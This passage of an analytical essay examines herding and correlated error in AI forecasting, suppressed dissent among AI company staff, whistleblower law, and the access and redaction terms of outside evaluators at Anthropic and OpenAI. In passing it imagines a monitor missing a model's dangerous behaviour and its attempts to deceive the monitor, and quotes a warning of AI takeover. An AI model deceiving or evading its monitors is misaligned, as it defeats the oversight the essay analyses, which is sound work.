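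This pattern is consistent with leaders having better information and exaggerating it slightly. It may also overstate their knowledge, because any optimist would look well informed after 18 months of unusually fast progress. Their statements are also harder to score than a panel's forecasts, because leaders seldom give probabilities or say exactly what would count as success.

AI company leaders whose forecasts differ from those of economists may still be copying one another. Amodei and Altman both named dates before 2030, which could reflect similar evidence from inside their companies or a fear of seeming less ambitious than a rival. Comparing their interviews with their companies' securities filings could help distinguish these explanations, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in a filing. If the forecasts in filings were consistently more cautious, the leaders would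 probably be exaggerating somewhat in public.

### AI forecasters that make the same mistakes

Forecasters can now consult AI models, which is another way their errors can become correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Under the formula for judges with correlated errors, three models with this correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent models, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would provide about as much as 2.1 independent people.

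However, forecasters' errors can be correlated even when they share no bias. If two people each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be 50 points too low if it lands heads and 50 points too high if it lands tails. Their errors are perfectly correlated, although both forecasts are as good as possible. Part of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could have predicted, so a fair comparison would use individual people's forecasts on the same questions. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

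Spiro also looked for signs that people had started to copy AI. On 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts later moved slightly towards the models' answers, possibly because both were getting closer to the truth. After Spiro adjusted for that, a 10-point gap between the community and the models was associated with a shift of about 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

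This test could easily have missed real copying, since Spiro estimates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The comparison also ended in early 2023, only a few months after ChatGPT's release and before the three models in the study existed. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to these models, which were much less accurate than they were.

That reason has since become stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI models and superforecasters were about equally accurate on a standard forecasting test, although the institute had last collected superforecasters' answers for it in 2024. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but by a small margin that could easily be due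 to chance.

Consulting an accurate AI usually improves a person's forecast. But if everyone on a panel consults the same one, the panel's average may be barely better than the AI's own answer. Adding AI forecasters does not necessarily help either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 did much worse than the best ten, probably because many of the others were weak.

### Collecting forecasts before discussion

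The simplest protection against herding is to collect everyone's forecast and reasons before anyone sees the others' answers, as the 2022 tournament did. Forecasters can then discuss the question and revise their answers. The organiser should keep both sets of forecasts, since the first shows how much people agreed independently and the second includes what they learned from one another. If discussion makes the forecasts more alike but no more accurate, forecasters are probably giving up useful information of their own.

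Organisers could also collect a forecast from members before they consult any AI models, and later ask which models they used. This would take more of the experts' time, and LEAP's surveys already take the median expert 44 minutes. Asking only a random subset of the panel to do this would reduce the burden and still show how much the models influence members' forecasts.

Forecasting separately cannot fix a mistake that people make because they all lack the same evidence. Some of that evidence is inside AI companies, and LEAP has trouble getting it. People at leading AI laboratories made up 18% of those the institute invited but only 8% of those who answered. The institute can give their answers more weight, but several panel members skip questions because they have inside information. They may be right to do so, since the information belongs to their employers, but the panel sometimes misses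 forecasts from the people who know most about a question.

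## Dissent by employees and outside evaluators

Employees of AI companies often have the evidence that forecasting panels lack. Suppose an engineer finds that her company's monitoring system misses some of a new model's dangerous behaviour. She may keep quiet because her colleagues seem satisfied and she decides she must have misread the results, as in an information cascade. She may be sure of the results but fear that objecting alone would damage her career, as in reputational herding. Or a contract may forbid her to discuss them.

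The contract would silence her even if she knew nothing about her colleagues' opinions, so it is not a herding mechanism. Cancelling it would let her speak, but it would not make her more confident or less afraid.

### How private doubt stays hidden

Social pressure can lead people to publicly state views they do not hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification". In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, he used the idea to explain why the fall of communism in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including people who had long wanted it.

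Suppose ten engineers all privately think that a model is not ready for release. One will object whatever the others do. Two will object once two colleagues have, and the other seven need three, four, five and so on up to nine, respectively. Only the first engineer objects, so a manager counts one person against the release and nine in favour. If one of the two who need two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one, she objects too. That brings in the other, and then each of the rest in turn, until all ten have objected even though nobody's opinion of the model has changed.

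An anonymous ballot would have shown ten votes against the release from the start. In an information cascade, a ballot might not have shown this opposition, because people come to believe that the majority is probably right. But Kuran argues that hidden opinions can eventually change too. People who conceal their doubts also conceal the reasons for them, so their colleagues hear only the arguments for the official view.

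Silence from employees is reassuring only if they feel free to speak. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that five engineers would notice it. If each would report it half the time, hearing no reports lowers the chance of a flaw to less than 1%, but if each would report it only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to 16%.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

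Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. Within days OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual.

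Until then, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they were satisfied with OpenAI's safety work or because they had signed a non-disparagement agreement. The agreements had the same effect as preference falsification, but people hid their views because of a contract rather than social pressure.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism over safety, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline for staff.

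Five of the seven former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" gave their names, but all four current employees who signed stayed anonymous. This is only suggestive because the group is so small, but it is the pattern we would expect if career risk kept people quiet even after OpenAI dropped its restrictive contracts.

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is harder to interpret. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that at least two economic researchers had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should build solutions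 to hard problems as well as publish research about them. A spokesperson said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

OpenAI may have suppressed unwelcome findings, or managers may have listened to the researchers and chosen other priorities. OpenAI's unpublished drafts would help settle this, especially if they were as good as the published ones.

### The firings of October 2026

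OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and the third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models and was auditing the incident for OpenAI.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why the three were fired. The company said in a public statement that a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says she was accused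 of reading an executive's email through access the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR. The company has repeatedly denied punishing the three for being outspoken, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the firings have made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three are not neutral witnesses, but the firings could discourage dissent even if OpenAI was right about the rules. An employee who cannot tell which conversation with an outside expert led to Korbak's firing has reason to avoid all such conversations.

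### What the law protects

California's main law protecting AI whistleblowers is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the United States Congress in May 2025, would go further than California's law in some ways.

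| | Who is protected | What they can report | What is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | Most other staff, contractors, and disclosures to the press |
| European Union | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and some other EU laws | Dangers that break none of these laws |
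| US federal bill | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Breaches of federal law linked to AI, security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public | Disclosures to the press |

California's law also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The state's general whistleblower law protects other staff, but mainly when they report that someone has broken the law, and a company can take a reckless risk without breaking any law. The European rules allow people to go public in some cases, for example if the authorities have not acted in time or the danger is imminent, but they may be little help to an engineer in San Francisco.

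Existing federal law protects people who report securities fraud. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, that protection could help an employee who reports that the company has misled shareholders about a danger.

None of these laws clearly covers someone who takes a concern to an outside evaluator. California's law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, and METR is none of these. So the law might not have protected Korbak even if his account is correct.

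### What evaluators can see and publish

Outside evaluators can report what employees cannot, and they do not depend on the company for promotion. But they need the company to give them access, and might soften their criticism to be invited back.

METR's experience at Anthropic is evidence against this. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic still let METR's staff work inside the company from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews with employees, examined internal data and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

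METR then criticised Anthropic again. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording was as consistent with 1.2 as with 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

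METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

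Readers saw a conclusion without most of the evidence for it, as later companies do in a cascade. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have drawn a different conclusion. The public evidence is weaker. METR's benchmark analysis put progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic's models, but at 1.4 times when it included other developers' models. If regulators, journalists and rival companies all repeat that progress has doubled, they are repeating one small team's assessment.

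Anthropic gives competition as its reason for the redactions. Its head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to a committee of the British Parliament on 4 December, refusing to provide the unredacted report and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. That would let someone else check METR's reasoning without giving Anthropic's rivals the details, if the committee could keep the copy secret and find people qualified to read it.

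OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, which is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models. The published terms for Apollo and Transluce can be compared with METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
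|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may redact or ask to have redacted | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

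An evaluator's right to disclose that its report was redacted stops a company from making the report look complete when it is not. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Even with this right, an evaluator may be unable to explain the danger it found well enough for other developers to look for it.

Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it can examine at least one of them, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. These could be the company's most capable models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside management will see them. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI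 sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but a long one could make a warning useless.

The rules on talking to staff do most to limit dissent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes a disputed observation hard to publish when only one engineer has seen the evidence. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees who fear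 their managers are unlikely to make contact on those terms.

Critics told NPR that this falls far short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Insiders who warn in public

Many people in AI warn the public about its risks, which is hard to reconcile with a general suppression of dissent. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback and led a safety team at OpenAI until 2021, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. His posts reached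 more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Huamani's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). The speaker of the New York City Council then invited him to testify at a hearing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

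Christiano has an established reputation and no longer works at OpenAI, so his openness is weak evidence of what a junior employee there would risk by speaking out. The two people who supported Coxon while still at Anthropic are better evidence. A petition to slow the pace of frontier AI, which Korbak and colleagues say 394 OpenAI employees signed, is better still. However, joining hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, as Kuran's account would predict.

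These warnings also agree with much of what the companies' leaders say. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for slower development. After METR's report came out, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wondered why it had surprised so many people when insiders "were already shouting from the rooftops". At a company where most people expect great danger, employees who think the danger is exaggerated may be the ones who hide their opinion.

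It is also much easier to warn that companies are moving too fast than to give specific evidence. An engineer who says that a particular monitor misses a third of a particular model's attempts to deceive it would help other developers more, but she would probably be revealing confidential information. As a result, the public can hear many warnings while the evidence needed to check them stays inside the companies.

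### Telling suppression from losing the argument

A company that listens to an objection and rejects it has not suppressed dissent, even if the company turns out to be wrong. One way to detect suppression is to compare what employees say under their own names with what they say anonymously.

A company could ask its staff whether they think its latest release was unsafe, and have each person privately toss a coin before answering. Those who get heads say yes whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth, so no manager can learn anyone's opinion from a yes. If 65% say yes, about 50 points of that come from people who got heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff think the release was unsafe. With 1,000 answers, the margin of error on that estimate is about six percentage points. The company could then compare the estimate with a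 survey that records names. If 28% call the release unsafe in the named survey, the critics have probably been outvoted, but if only 5% do, many of them are hiding their views.

This comparison would not detect employees who have talked themselves out of their doubts. To find them, the company could collect anonymous opinions before and after a meeting, as forecasting panels can. Doubters who change their minds after learning only how many colleagues disagree with them may be in a cascade.

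Disciplinary records could help settle disputes like the one over OpenAI's firings. An independent reviewer could check whether the company has also dismissed people who handled information the same way but had raised no safety concerns. If it usually only warned them, its explanation would be much less convincing.

Someone who has seen both the full and redacted versions of a report needs to check the redactions in a similar way. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will be able to do this for Transluce's findings by checking whether OpenAI removed unfavourable evidence more often than favourable evidence that was just as commercially sensitive.
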